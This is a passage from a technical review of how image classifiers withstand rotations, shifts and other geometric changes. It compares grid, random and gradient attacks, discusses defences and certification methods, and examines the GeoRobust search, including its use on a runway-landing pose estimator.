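| 200 gradient steps | 79.8 | 62.7 | 63.1 |
| Worst-of-10 | 73.3 | 20.1 | 47.8 |
| Grid of 775 | 26.0 | 2.8 | 31.4 |

The grid search cut the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to almost zero, and ten random tries lowered it far more than 200 gradient steps did. The reverse is true of pixel noise, where gradient attacks are the strongest available and a grid search over thousands of pixel values is impossible.

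Much of the damage came from combining rotation with shift. On MNIST, accuracy was 89.8% under the grid's shifts alone, 71.0% under its rotations alone, and 26.0% under both together. Even if the shifts and the rotations fooled the classifier on entirely different digits, at least 34.8% of the digits were misclassified only when the two were combined. A test that varies one parameter at a time would miss all of these.

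The success of worst-of-10 on a given picture depends on how much of the range fools the network. If a fraction p of the combinations fool it, ten random draws find at least one with probability 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰. That is 89% for p = 0.2, 40% for p = 0.05 and only 10% for p = 0.01. On CIFAR-10, the network classified 60.9% of pictures correctly after one random transformation. If every picture had been equally vulnerable, ten draws would have left under 1% correct, but they left 20%. So the network is fooled almost anywhere in the range on some pictures and only in small parts of it on others. Grid search has its advantage on the latter, because ten random draws can easily miss those small parts.

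### Why the gradient search failed

To find the cause, Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss for a few randomly chosen images as the angle and the horizontal shift varied. The surfaces had many local maxima, many of them low. Gradient ascent stops at the nearest peak, and a low peak may not change the label. The MNIST surfaces had fewer peaks but large flat regions, where the gradient is too small to guide the search well.

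With pixel noise, earlier studies had found that searches from different starting points end at peaks of similar loss, so it hardly matters which peak a search reaches. Engstrom and colleagues suspect that rotations and translations behave differently because they have so few parameters. A search that can change thousands of pixels can nearly always find a direction that raises the loss, but a search over only an angle and two shifts can easily reach a point where no direction does. The early version of ManiFool fits this explanation, since it succeeded on more digits when it had more parameters. The problem also appears outside image classification, where *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation* (2026) reports that adding contrast as a second parameter beside rotation made the search space less convex.

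Part of the flatness may come from the loss itself. With two labels, the usual loss is ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ), where m is the correct label's lead over the other. If a rotation halves the lead from 10 to 5, the loss rises only from 0.00005 to 0.007, which would still look flat on a plot.

Engstrom and colleagues took 50 random pictures from each data set and plotted every angle at which the network was wrong. For many pictures, these angles didn't form one interval. A network might misclassify a photograph at 8°, classify it correctly at 14° and misclassify it again at 22°. It is therefore unsafe to test only the two ends of the range, or to assume that a network that classifies a picture correctly at 20° will also do so at 10°.

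One of the results is hard to explain by local maxima. The gradient attack started from a random transformation, but on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet it lowered accuracy only about as much as a single random transformation. A search that climbs should end with a higher loss than it started with, even if it stops at a low local maximum, so the 200 steps apparently didn't reliably increase the loss. The steps had a fixed length, and Engstrom and colleagues don't mention checking that each one increased the loss. This gradient search was very weak, but a more careful one might have done better.

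### How much the grid misses

The most damaging transformation found by the grid search is taken as the worst case, but the search can miss worse ones between grid points. Its angles are 2° apart. Its shifts are 1.5 pixels apart on CIFAR-10 and 12 pixels apart on ImageNet, so it tests no ImageNet shift between 0 and 12 pixels.

*Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml, 2019) used the same 775-point grid to test its CIFAR-10 networks. To check the grid's spacing, the study compared it with a grid of 7,500 combinations, with angles about 0.8° apart and shifts about 0.7 pixels apart. The finer grid lowered the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 network with worst-of-10 training from 70.4% to 68.3%. Across the nine networks tested on three data sets, accuracy fell by 0.4 to 2.5 percentage points.

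That error is small compared with the 60-point gap between the gradient attack and the grid on CIFAR-10. But all nine networks were trained against rotations and shifts, and none used ImageNet photographs, where the grid's shifts are much further apart. The 31.4% figure for ImageNet is therefore the most likely to be too high.

### Does the criticism apply to ManiFool?

Engstrom and colleagues criticize ManiFool on three points. They find its geodesic distance harder to interpret than a range of angles and shifts. They consider it unclear how close its transformations are to the true minimum, given the local maxima. They also think fine-tuning on the images ManiFool generates works less well than their worst-of-10 training.

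The first objection is fair about the distance, but it doesn't affect the search. ManiFool returns a transformation, from which anyone can read the rotation in degrees and the translation in pixels.

The second deserves more attention because ManiFool differs from the gradient attack in the table. Its line search guards against steps that make things worse and, like its momentum, can carry it past a shallow local minimum. ManiFool also follows the lead between two labels instead of the loss, and its step length doesn't depend on the size of the gradient, so regions where only the loss is flat should be less of a problem.

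These features seem to matter. On MNIST, ManiFool's average distances came within 1% to 9% of Manitest's, while the network still classified 79.8% of digits correctly under the plain gradient attack, compared with 26.0% under grid search. But the two comparisons measure different things. ManiFool can use as large a transformation as it needs, and a large enough shift fools a network on any digit, whereas the gradient attack fails if it finds no misclassification within the allowed range.

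MNIST was also the easiest test available. Engstrom and colleagues saw fewer local maxima there than on photographs, and Kanbak and colleagues didn't compare ManiFool with any other search on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. So the second criticism still applies to the networks that ManiFool was designed to measure. A line search and momentum help with small bumps, but every ManiFool search starts from the original picture, and the method has no way to find fooling transformations on the far side of a wide rise.

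The third criticism is the weakest. The ManiFool result is a distance for affine transformations, while the worst-of-10 result is an accuracy for rotations and shifts, so comparing them can't show which method was more effective. Worst-of-10 training also ran from the start, while ManiFool training adjusted a finished network. Engstrom and colleagues attribute the apparent difference to gradient searches getting stuck at local maxima, but later evidence counts against that explanation. Yang and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with a weak gradient search, and these did almost as well under grid search as networks with worst-of-10 training (69.7% against 71.2%), so a search can miss the worst transformation and still supply useful training images.

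Running ManiFool and a fine grid on the same deep network would settle the second point. For each picture, one would check whether ManiFool fools the network at a shorter geodesic distance than any grid point does. Nobody seems to have done this. Dumont, Maggio and Montalvo (2018) cite ManiFool in *Robustness of Rotation-Equivariant Networks to Adversarial Perturbations* but attack their networks with a grid. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2023) compare a grid, random tries and a global search on a ResNet-50 in *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-Scale Neural Networks*, but they don't include ManiFool or any other gradient method.

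### Lost corners and black borders

The networks might have failed because part of the object left the frame, or because the black areas at the edge confused them.

For the black-canvas test, Engstrom and colleagues trained new networks on pictures padded with black so that rotations and translations kept the whole picture in view. The grid search still reduced accuracy to 6.6% on CIFAR-10, compared with 2.8% without the canvas, and to 15.4% on ImageNet, compared with 31.4% without it. Missing content therefore can't be the main cause of the drop in accuracy. Engstrom and colleagues don't explain why the ImageNet network did worse with the canvas.

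To test the second explanation, they switched from black to mirror padding on CIFAR-10. The grid search left the standard network with 5.4% accuracy under mirror padding and 8.1% under black padding, so black edges aren't necessary for the attack either. They don't explain why the main experiment gives 2.8% for black padding.

Networks trained on transformed pictures were more robust when the attack used the same padding as their training. A network trained on random rotations and shifts with black padding kept 59.9% accuracy under a grid search with black padding, but only 40.6% with mirror padding. A network trained with mirror padding kept 54.0% with mirror padding and 41.5% with black. Alternating between the two during training gave 57.0% with black and 52.6% with mirror. Some of the robustness gained from augmentation is therefore specific to the artificial borders, which a real camera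 wouldn't produce.

### Training against pixel noise doesn't help

By 2019, the standard defence against pixel noise was adversarial training with a limit on the change to each pixel. Engstrom and colleagues tested whether this also protects against rotations and translations. On CIFAR-10, a network trained this way had 6.0% accuracy under the grid search, compared with 2.8% for a standard network, but its accuracy on ordinary pictures was only 80.2%. On MNIST, the adversarially trained network did much worse than the standard one, with 1.2% accuracy under the grid search compared with 26.0%.

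The gradient attack was also most misleading on that MNIST network, where it left accuracy at 81.2%. That result alone would have made the network look slightly more robust than the standard one, when it was far more fragile.

Later results on ImageNet are similar. Wang and colleagues attacked two versions of the Inception v3 network with combined rotations, shifts and rescalings. Accuracy fell to 28.2% for the standard version and 30.6% for the one with adversarial training.

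*Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) gives a theoretical reason why robustness to pixel noise can conflict with robustness to shifts. It analyses an artificial task with two labels, where each picture has one strong clue at a particular position and many weak clues elsewhere. Noise that slightly alters every pixel can overturn the weak clues, so a classifier that resists noise has to rely on the strong one. But a shift of up to 3 pixels each way can move the strong clue to any of 49 positions and hide it among the others. A classifier that resists shifts can ignore those positions and use the weak clues, but this makes it vulnerable to noise. The paper proves that the trade-off is unavoidable for this task. Real photographs contain many clues of both kinds, so the conflict may be milder for them.

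Training a network against both pixel noise and spatial changes makes it somewhat robust to each. But *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations* (2022) found that even the best joint training method fell short of specialised networks in all but one of the settings tested. Attacks are easier to combine than defences. When Engstrom and colleagues added pixel noise to rotations and shifts, the total loss in accuracy was roughly the sum of the losses from each attack alone.

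### Random transformations, worst-of-10 and voting

The obvious defence is data augmentation with random rotations and shifts. Worst-of-10 training goes further by making ten random versions of an image each time it is used, running the network on all of them and training on the one with the highest loss. This takes about six times as long as standard training. Replacing the ten random tries with a grid search would find versions with higher loss but could make training hundreds of times slower.

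The third defence works after training. The network labels several copies of the input picture, each randomly rotated by up to 15° and shifted by up to 5%, and returns the most common label. The table gives accuracy under the grid search.

| Defence | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.0 | 2.8 | 31.4 |
| Random transformations | 95.8 | 58.9 | 32.9 |
| Worst-of-10 training | 97.3 | 69.2 | 52.8 |
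| Worst-of-10 training and voting | 97.0 | 77.3 | 56.5 |

Training on random transformations nearly solved the problem on MNIST but barely helped on ImageNet, where it also cut accuracy on ordinary photographs from 76.0% to 66.0%. ImageNet worst-case accuracy rose from 45.0% to 47.3% under rotations alone but fell from 60.4% to 45.7% under shifts alone. Standard ImageNet training already includes random crops, which shift the object within the frame. A network trained without them had only 16.5% accuracy under the full grid, so the "undefended" ImageNet network in the table already had a partial defence.

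Worst-of-10 training did much better than random augmentation on ImageNet without reducing accuracy on ordinary photographs, which was 76.1%. It concentrates on the versions of an image that the network still misclassifies, whereas random augmentation mostly uses versions that the network already classifies correctly.

Voting helps only if the network already handles most small transformations. For the standard MNIST network, it reduced accuracy under grid search from 26.0% to 18.8%. For the standard CIFAR-10 network, it raised accuracy under grid search from 2.8% to 7.9% but lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures from 92.6% to 80.4%, because it replaced a picture the network could classify with several it often misclassified. Combined with worst-of-10 training over a slightly wider range (rotations up to 40°), voting gave 81.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under grid search, the best result in the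 study.

### Penalising changes in the output

Worst-of-10 training rewards the network for labelling the transformed picture correctly. Yang and colleagues add a direct penalty for treating the two versions differently:

total loss = ℓ(f(x′), y) + λ · D(f(x′), f(x)).

Here x is the original picture, x′ is a transformed copy and y is the correct label. ℓ is the ordinary loss, D measures how much the network's predictions for the two pictures differ, and λ is the weight of the penalty. D can be the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ.

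They tested several versions on a 32-layer ResNet with CIFAR-10 and averaged the results over five training runs.

| Training | Original pictures | Grid of 775 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.1 | 9.5 |
| Random transformations | 89.9 | 58.3 |
| Random transformations and penalty | 89.3 | 73.5 |
| Worst-of-10 | 91.8 | 71.2 |
| Worst-of-10 and penalty | 90.4 | 77.5 |
| Gradient search and penalty | 90.0 | 78.9 |

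With the penalty, random transformations did slightly better than worst-of-10 did without it, and needed a fraction of the computation. Trying 20 transformations instead of ten made training take about three times as long and added less than one percentage point. The weak gradient search gave the best result, which is further evidence that good training pictures don't have to come from a strong attack.

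The figures are somewhat optimistic because Yang and colleagues chose λ based on results on the test images. But the penalty helped over a wide range of λ values, so this choice can't explain the whole improvement.

They also prove that robustness to transformations needn't reduce ordinary accuracy. If every transformed version of a picture has the same correct label, a classifier that minimises the worst-case loss also minimises the ordinary loss. The proof assumes unlimited data and a network flexible enough to be exactly invariant. On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, worst-of-10 training with the penalty raised accuracy from 95.5% to 96.1% on ordinary pictures and from 18.9% to 92.7% under the grid. On CIFAR-10, ordinary accuracy fell by one to three points in the versions shown above that use a penalty, so robustness may still reduce ordinary accuracy when data is limited.

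### Building invariance into the network

An alternative is to design the network so that rotating the picture changes its internal responses predictably. Yang and colleagues tested one such design, G-ResNet44, which handles quarter turns and mirror images exactly. With standard training, its accuracy was 16.9% under the CIFAR-10 grid search, against 9.5% for the ordinary ResNet. Training with random rotations raised this to 71.6%, slightly less than the ordinary ResNet achieved with random transformations and the penalty. Exact handling of quarter turns evidently gives little protection against rotations of 10° or 20°.

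Dumont and colleagues had earlier reported a clearer benefit. On CIFAR-10, rotations of up to 10° and shifts of up to 3 pixels fooled a similar network 70% of the time on average, compared with 88% for an ordinary ResNet. But their ordinary ResNet was strangely fragile. Shifts alone fooled it 89% of the time, while the standard network of Engstrom and colleagues labelled 89% of pictures correctly after a random shift of the same size. On ImageNet, the fooling rate fell only from 6.8% to 5.7%.

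Research on such designs has continued with vision transformers. *Alias-Free ViT* (2025) tests several transformers against worst-case shifts, including shifts by fractions of a pixel, and reports that its modified version is more robust than the standard ones.

### Six parameters instead of three

Ten random tries cover a range of angles and shifts fairly well, but they cover a smaller share of the possible transformations as the number of parameters grows. In *Affine-Invariant Robust Training*, Barbany Mayor (2020) extended the attack on MNIST to affine transformations by adding a slant of up to 20° and separate horizontal and vertical scalings between 0.6 and 1.4.

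A network with standard training classified 98.9% of ordinary digits correctly, but only 0.2% under a worst-of-10 attack, which tries ten random transformations of each digit and keeps the most damaging one. Worst-of-10 training raised accuracy under that attack to 75.9%. When the attacker tried 100 transformations instead of ten, accuracy dropped to 39.6%, so ten tries had missed much of the remaining weakness.

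Barbany Mayor hoped to find harmful transformations more efficiently with an evolution strategy. This method keeps the worst transformation so far for each picture, tries a random one near it, and switches to the new one if the network does worse on it. It searches more widely after a success and more narrowly after a failure. During training, the search for each picture resumes in each epoch where it left off in the last. The method needs no gradient, so it doesn't depend on a smooth loss, but it can still get stuck near a local maximum.

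With only rotations and shifts, the evolution strategy was a weaker attack than random guessing. Ten tries left a standard network with 37.6% accuracy, compared with 27.2% for the worst of ten random guesses (worst-of-10), and 100 tries did no better than ten. The strategy was more useful in training. Training with 50 tries per picture gave 90.1% accuracy under grid search, compared with 87.2% for worst-of-10 training, but this comparison favours the evolution strategy because it used five times as many tries.

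With six parameters, training with ten tries of the strategy became unstable. Two of three runs came close to worst-of-10 training, and the third did much worse. A more elaborate version, designed to learn how the parameters interact, was far worse than worst-of-10 training in all four of its variants, and two of them produced networks no better than guessing. Barbany Mayor concludes that worst-of-10 is the better choice for affine transformations.

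The study gives no grid results for six parameters. With 31 angles and five values for each of the other five parameters, a grid would need 96,875 trials per picture, 125 times as many as for rotations and shifts.

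## GeoRobust: global search, and its use on a runway-landing system

GeoRobust, a global search method that Wang and colleagues published in 2023, needs far fewer trials than a grid search because it concentrates them where the classifier is closest to an error. It also estimates how much worse the classifier could do between the tested points, but this estimate is easy to mistake for a proof.

### What a limit on the slope rules out

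Let f be the lead of the correct label over its strongest rival as someone turns a picture. If f is 4 at −18°, it could still drop below zero at −17° and recover by −16°, unless something limits how fast it can change. A function with such a limit is called a Lipschitz function. It has a number K, the Lipschitz constant, such that for any two points x and x′

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ K ‖x − x′‖.

If K is 0.4 per degree, a lead of 4 can't fall below zero within 10° of the tested angle, so one test at −18° rules out misclassification at every angle between −28° and −8°. If K is 0.8 per degree, the same test rules it out only within 5° on each side.

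This also works with several parameters. Divide the range into boxes and test the centre c of each one. If the farthest point of a box is at distance d from its centre, then everywhere in the box

f ≥ f(c) − Kd.

When this bound is above zero for every box, a finite number of tests has shown that none of the infinitely many transformations in the range fools the classifier.

Wang and colleagues prove that rotation, shift and scaling with bilinear interpolation are Lipschitz operations, and they cite earlier proofs that common kinds of network are Lipschitz too. These results show that some K exists, but finding it is difficult. Calculating the smallest valid K for a neural network is NP-hard, which means no known method can do it efficiently for large networks. A safe overestimate is often too large to be useful, because the bound stays below zero until the boxes are tiny.

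DIRECT, an optimisation method from 1993, does not need a value for the Lipschitz constant K. Jones and Martins (2020) report in *The DIRECT algorithm* that the method usually performs well with up to six variables. GeoRobust adapts DIRECT to image classifiers.

### Dividing a box of transformations

GeoRobust looks for the transformation with the lowest margin,

ℓ(θ) = F_y(I_θ) − max F_k(I_θ)  over all labels k other than y.

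Here θ lists the angle, scale and shifts, I_θ is the transformed picture, y is the correct label and F_k is the network's score for label k. The network is wrong when the margin ℓ is negative. ManiFool runs a separate search for each rival label, whereas this margin uses whichever rival label scores highest at θ. GeoRobust needs the label scores but no gradients.

The user sets a range for each parameter. GeoRobust rescales every range to length 1, so the allowed transformations form a cube with the original picture at its centre. A full range of rotation then counts as much as a full range of shift, so the chosen ranges determine how many degrees of rotation are equivalent to a shift of one pixel.

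Each round has three steps:

1. In every box chosen for division, GeoRobust tests the points one third of a side length from the centre, in both directions along each of the longest sides.
2. It cuts the box into thirds so that each tested point becomes the centre of a new box. It cuts first along the side where it found the lowest margin, which gives the most promising points the largest boxes.
3. It chooses the boxes to divide in the next round.

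The old centre remains the centre of the middle third, so its test still counts.

The choice in step 3 is where DIRECT avoids needing K. It keeps a box p, with centre c_p and size σ_p (half its longest side), if at least one positive value of K would give p the lowest bound of all:

ℓ(c_p) − Kσ_p ≤ ℓ(c_q) − Kσ_q  for every other box q.

A small K favours boxes with a low margin at the centre, and a large K favours big boxes that the search has hardly explored. DIRECT allows every K, so it usually selects some boxes of each kind. It skips a box if the possible improvement on the best margin so far is negligible.

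The original DIRECT considers only the best box of each size, while GeoRobust can consider more than one, usually two in the published tests. Testing them in one batch adds little time, and the search needs fewer rounds.

### Two rounds with one angle

In this example, a picture can be rotated by up to 27° in either direction, and GeoRobust selects one box of each size. The original picture has a margin of 5.

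In round one, the search tests −18° and 18° and finds margins of 4 and 2. It now has three boxes, all 18° wide, so it chooses the one with the lowest margin, which runs from 9° to 27°.

In round two, it tests 12° and 24°, the centres of the outer thirds of that box, and finds margins of 3 and 1. The range is now divided into five boxes.

| Box | Tested angle | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| −27° to −9° | −18° | 4 |
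| −9° to 9° | 0° | 5 |
| 9° to 15° | 12° | 3 |
| 15° to 21° | 18° | 2 |
| 21° to 27° | 24° | 1 |

The best small box extends 3° from its centre, so its bound is 1 − 3K. The best large box extends 9°, so its bound is 4 − 9K. The small box has the lower bound if K is less than 0.5 per degree, and the large box does if K is greater. The search therefore divides both in round three. It does not divide the other three boxes yet, because each is the same size as one of these two but has a higher margin.

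Round three tests −24°, −12°, 22° and 26°. If the margin at −12° is −0.4, that rotation fools the network, even though the margin had been falling on the opposite side. A gradient search starting at 18° would probably have moved towards 24° and missed −12°.

### The transformation matrix as printed

Wang and colleagues describe their transformations with a formula that traces each new pixel (x′, y′) back to its source (x, y):

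x = λ cos γ · x′ − sin γ · y′ + t₁,  y = sin γ · x′ + λ cos γ · y′ + t₂.

They call γ the rotation angle and λ the scaling factor, but λ multiplies only the cosine terms. *Certified geometric robustness* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2026) gives rotation and scaling as separate matrices, and their product has the scaling factor on all four sine and cosine terms.

The printed formula still produces a rotation combined with a uniform scaling, but not by the stated amounts. The true angle φ and factor s are

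tan φ = tan γ / λ,  s = √(λ² cos² γ + sin² γ).

For γ = 20° and λ = 1.1, the formula gives a rotation of 18.3° and a factor of 1.09. For γ = 20° and λ = 0.9, it gives 22.0° and 0.91, so a search limited to 20° would slightly exceed its limit. At γ = 90°, λ would have no effect.

The error doesn't affect tests of rotation alone or scaling alone. In the combined tests, which go up to 20° of rotation and a 10% change of scale, it is probably too small to change how the networks compare. It could also be a misprint that isn't in the program.

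### Convergence, an estimate and a proof

Wang and colleagues write of "provable guarantees" and "verified" accuracy. GeoRobust offers a search that would find the worst transformation if it ran long enough, and a lower bound based on an estimated slope. It does not prove that no transformation in the range fools the network, although those terms can also refer to such a proof.

**Convergence.** DIRECT divides one of the largest boxes in every round, so all boxes eventually become small and the tested points come arbitrarily close to every transformation. Jones and Martins show that any deterministic method guaranteed to converge to the global minimum of every continuous function has to test this densely. If it left a gap, someone could add a deeper minimum inside the gap. The method would get the same test results and return the same answer, which would now be wrong.

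For n parameters, Wang and colleagues prove that after T rounds the lowest margin found exceeds the true minimum by less than

K · (T + 1)^(−1/n).

With four parameters, halving this bound takes about 16 times as many rounds. After 150 rounds, the limit in GeoRobust's ImageNet tests, the bound is still 0.29K. If K is 20 across the rescaled range, the true minimum could be up to 5.7 below the best result found. The search normally does much better than this worst case, but the theorem can't show that it did so on a particular picture.

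Global search can also spend a long time near a local minimum. In one of Jones and Martins's examples, DIRECT spent 255 of its first 415 tests around a minimum that wasn't the lowest. They had switched off the rule against negligible improvements; using it reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. GeoRobust also limits how many times it can divide a box, so even with unlimited time it would only test points on a very fine grid.

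**The estimated bound.** When GeoRobust stops, it takes the box with the lowest margin at its centre and calculates

ℓ* = ℓ(c) − K̂σ,

where K̂ is the steepest slope it has measured between tested points, and σ is half the sum of the box's side lengths. If ℓ* is above zero, Wang and colleagues count the picture as verified.

For example, in the search over one angle, the steepest slope measured after round two is 1/6 per degree and the best box is the one around 24°, so ℓ* = 1 − 3/6 = 0.5. If the search stopped there, the picture would count as verified even though a rotation of −12° fools the network.

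The measured slope was far too low. Between −18° and −12° the margin falls by 4.4 in 6°, or 0.73 per degree. A slope measured between two points can never exceed the true K, but it can fall below it. For this reason, some other methods that Jones and Martins describe multiply the steepest measured slope by a safety factor, which GeoRobust does not do. The estimate also covers only one box, and the failure was in another. Wang and colleagues say that the bound depends on the best box containing the true minimum, but the search cannot check whether it does.

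One way to prove robustness is relaxation, which replaces the set of transformed pictures with a larger set that is easier to analyse. In *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation*, Batten, Zheng and colleagues (2024) bound the brightness of each pixel as the picture turns. They test some angles and fit straight segments above and below the measured values. These bounds might fail between the tested angles, so they move the segments outwards by an amount calculated from a Lipschitz constant for the pixel.

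That constant is much easier to find than one for a whole network, because it depends only on the picture and the transformation. For example, the source point of a pixel ten places from the centre moves 0.17 pixels per degree of rotation. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, bilinear interpolation can't change that pixel's brightness by more than about 0.25 per degree.

A separate program, called a verifier, then calculates what outputs the network could give for any picture inside these limits. If the correct label always scores highest, this proves that the network classifies the image correctly at every angle in the range. If not, the result is inconclusive, because the limits also allow pictures that no rotation could produce.

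Batten and colleagues certified 92.9% of handwritten digits on a small network for all rotations up to 30°, compared with 87.8% for an earlier method, DeepG. Much of the gain came from a more precise verifier. Cohen and colleagues then redesigned DeepG's calculations for graphics processors. They certified 65% of pictures for all rotations up to 10° on a small CIFAR-10 network that labelled 74% of ordinary pictures correctly, taking 1.9 seconds per picture. On TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs, they certified 18% for rotations up to 5°.

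**Proof by smoothing.** Randomised smoothing adds random changes to a picture many times and returns the network's most common answer. When one label wins by a wide margin, a small further change to the picture can't alter that answer. *TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) applies this to rotation by adding pixel noise at many closely spaced angles and calculating a limit on how much the picture can change between them.

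They certified 30.4% of ImageNet photographs for all rotations up to 30°, which the relaxation methods cannot do. But the certificate applies to the smoothed classifier rather than the network, and it holds with 99.9% confidence because it relies on random samples. Smoothing also lowers accuracy. Their smoothed ImageNet classifier labelled 46.2% of ordinary photographs correctly, compared with 74.4% for a standard network.

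### GeoRobust against random tries and a grid

Wang and colleagues compared GeoRobust with random tries and grid search on a ResNet-50 that labelled 74% of the original ImageNet photographs correctly. They allowed rotations of up to 20°, rescaling by up to 10% and shifts of up to 22.4 pixels, a tenth of the picture's width. The table gives the percentage of pictures that the network still labelled correctly under each test, with the number of trials per picture in brackets.

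| Transformations | GeoRobust | Random tries | Grid search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotations | 58 (667) | 58 (2,000) | 58 (2,000) |
| Shifts | 57 (1,046) | 57 (4,000) | 59 (5,000) |
| Rotations and shifts | 46 (1,187) | 51 (6,000) | 49 (10,000) |
| Rotations, shifts and scalings | 46 (1,295) | 49 (8,000) | 46 (100,000) |

With one parameter, all three methods agree, so there is little reason to prefer a complicated search. With all four parameters, GeoRobust matched a grid of 100,000 combinations using about 1/77 as many trials. It took 4.5 seconds per picture, compared with 251 seconds for the grid and 19 for random sampling.

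GeoRobust's lower figure for rotations and shifts is harder to interpret. GeoRobust may have found fooling transformations that the grid missed. But Wang and colleagues count a picture as verified only if the estimated bound is above zero, so some pictures may have gone unverified even though the search never fooled the network on them.

These results cover four parameters, and six or eight would be harder. Jones and Martins describe a test function of two variables on which DIRECT needed 51 trials to get within 1% of the minimum. When they added a third variable that had no effect on the function, DIRECT needed 839 trials.

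Wang and colleagues also report that GeoRobust outperforms certification methods on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. For a CIFAR-10 network and rotations of up to 30°, GeoRobust counts 66.4% of pictures as safe, and the certification method TSS counts 63.6%. Checking a grid of 2,000 angles also gives 66.4%, which suggests that GeoRobust found nearly all the failures. But the higher figure doesn't make GeoRobust a better certifier. Certification is cautious by design and may leave out pictures that are in fact safe, while a search that misses failures counts unsafe pictures as safe. GeoRobust would therefore be expected to give a higher figure even if both methods worked perfectly as designed.

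### Eighteen ImageNet classifiers

Because GeoRobust is fast and needs only label scores, Wang and colleagues could test 18 ready-made ImageNet classifiers, with 19 million to 300 million parameters, on the same ranges of rotation, shift and scaling. The next table covers 12 of them. "Under attack" is the percentage of pictures on which the search found no failure, and "estimated bound" is the percentage on which ℓ* was also above zero.

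| Network | Parameters (millions) | Original pictures | Under attack | Estimated bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 22 | 64.4 | 10.6 | 9.0 |
| ResNet-50 | 26 | 78.4 | 54.0 | 31.1 |
| Wide ResNet-50 | 69 | 81.6 | 49.4 | 40.0 |
| ResNet-101 | 45 | 80.0 | 54.2 | 48.2 |
| ResNet-152 | 60 | 79.4 | 53.8 | 46.2 |
| ViT, 32-pixel patches | 88 | 75.6 | 23.4 | 19.0 |
| ViT, 16-pixel patches | 86 | 81.4 | 41.2 | 34.2 |
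| Large ViT, 16-pixel patches | 300 | 83.4 | 49.2 | 40.2 |
| BEiT | 65 | 83.8 | 56.4 | 52.0 |
| Large BEiT | 230 | 85.6 | 65.6 | 58.2 |
| gMLP | 19 | 78.0 | 40.8 | 36.8 |
| Swin | 88 | 80.2 | 34.6 | 13.2 |

ViT, BEiT and Swin are vision transformers. Even the most robust network, the large BEiT, lost 20 percentage points of accuracy under attack, and ResNet-34 lost more than 50.

Across the 18 networks, the number of parameters is only weakly related to accuracy under attack, although Wang and colleagues conclude that networks with more parameters are more robust. The rank correlation between the two, calculated from the published figures, is about 0.23, where 1 means the rankings agree completely and 0 means they are unrelated. The large versions of ViT and BEiT did better than the smaller ones. But the two smaller ViTs are nearly the same size, and the one with 16-pixel patches scored 41.2%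 while the one with 32-pixel patches scored 23.4%.

Accuracy on the original pictures is a much better guide, with a rank correlation of about 0.80. This agrees with Gruver and colleagues, who found that more accurate networks respond less to small transformations. Part of the correlation is automatic, since a picture the network already gets wrong also counts as a failure under attack.

The other conclusion is that deepening a network helps more than widening it, but the attack results don't show a steady benefit from depth. Accuracy under attack was 54.0% for ResNet-50, 54.2% for ResNet-101 and 53.8% for ResNet-152. The large jump comes between ResNet-34 and ResNet-50, but their accuracy on ordinary pictures also differs by 14 points.

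Depth looks more useful in the last column, where the score rises from 31.1% for ResNet-50 to 48.2% for ResNet-101. However, GeoRobust averaged 805 trials per picture on ResNet-50 and about 1,290 on ResNet-101. A shorter search tends to leave larger boxes, which lower the estimated bound even if the network is just as robust. It may also miss failures, in which case ResNet-50's 54.0% under attack is too high. The evidence for width is equally weak. The only widened network in the comparison, the wide ResNet-50, did worse than the ordinary one under attack but better on the estimated bound.

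### A landing system that looks for the runway

In August 2026, Theau and Ducoffe applied GeoRobust to a system that helps an aircraft land when satellite navigation or radio guidance fails. Their study, *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation*, tests two programs that run in sequence. A neural network called YOLOv8-Pose finds the four corners of the runway in a camera picture. A geometric solver then calculates the camera's position from the corners' locations in the picture and their known real-world coordinates.

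The output is a position instead of a label, so a failure needs a new definition. Theau and Ducoffe count a picture as a failure if the calculated position is more than 1,000 metres from the true one. GeoRobust then minimises

ℓ(θ) = 1,000 − (position error in metres),

which is negative when the system fails. Rolling the aircraft tilts the picture but doesn't move the camera, so the correct position stays the same.

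A limit of 1,000 metres is loose. On 1,000 unaltered pictures, the system with its usual solver had a median error of about 200 metres, or 6% of the distance. The typical distance was therefore probably a little over three kilometres, so an estimated position could be wrong by more than a quarter of the distance and still be within the limit.

The attacks used 100 random pictures of landing approaches, with roll angles of up to 2° in the mildest test and 30° in the most extreme. Theau and Ducoffe compared GeoRobust with random search and with APGD, a standard gradient attack that they adapted to search over angles. APGD did no better than random search, which is consistent with the 2019 results on image classifiers. GeoRobust left the fewest pictures within the 1,000-metre limit at every range of angles.

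They then let the attacks change the contrast as well. With roll up to 10° and the contrast multiplied by a factor between 0.7 and 1.4, GeoRobust's median error passed 1,000 metres within 2 seconds per picture, which means it had made the system fail on about half the pictures. APGD's median error levelled off at around 500 metres. At the widest ranges, with roll up to 30° and contrast factors from 0.4 to 2.5, GeoRobust made the system fail on nearly every picture.

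The comparison may make gradient attacks look weaker than they are. The usual solver has no usable gradient, so APGD used a replacement called BPnP. Theau and Ducoffe argue that BPnP is faithful because its median error was 238 metres, similar to the usual solver's 201. But its mean relative error was 58.6%, which they attribute to severe outliers in the detected corners. An attack is meant to produce such outliers, so BPnP may be least reliable on the inputs APGD is searching for.

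### What the landing results establish

The failures are the strongest part of the study, much stronger than its claims about safety. Each failure is a specific roll angle, in some tests combined with a specific contrast, at which the system gives a bad position or none, and anyone can check it by rerunning the system.

Theau and Ducoffe report that in ten rounds GeoRobust reduced the area that could contain the worst transformation by more than 80%, and that it discards "mathematically safe regions". They measure the remaining area as the total size of the boxes selected for division in the current round, divided by the size of the whole range. But DIRECT keeps the boxes it passes over and may select them later.

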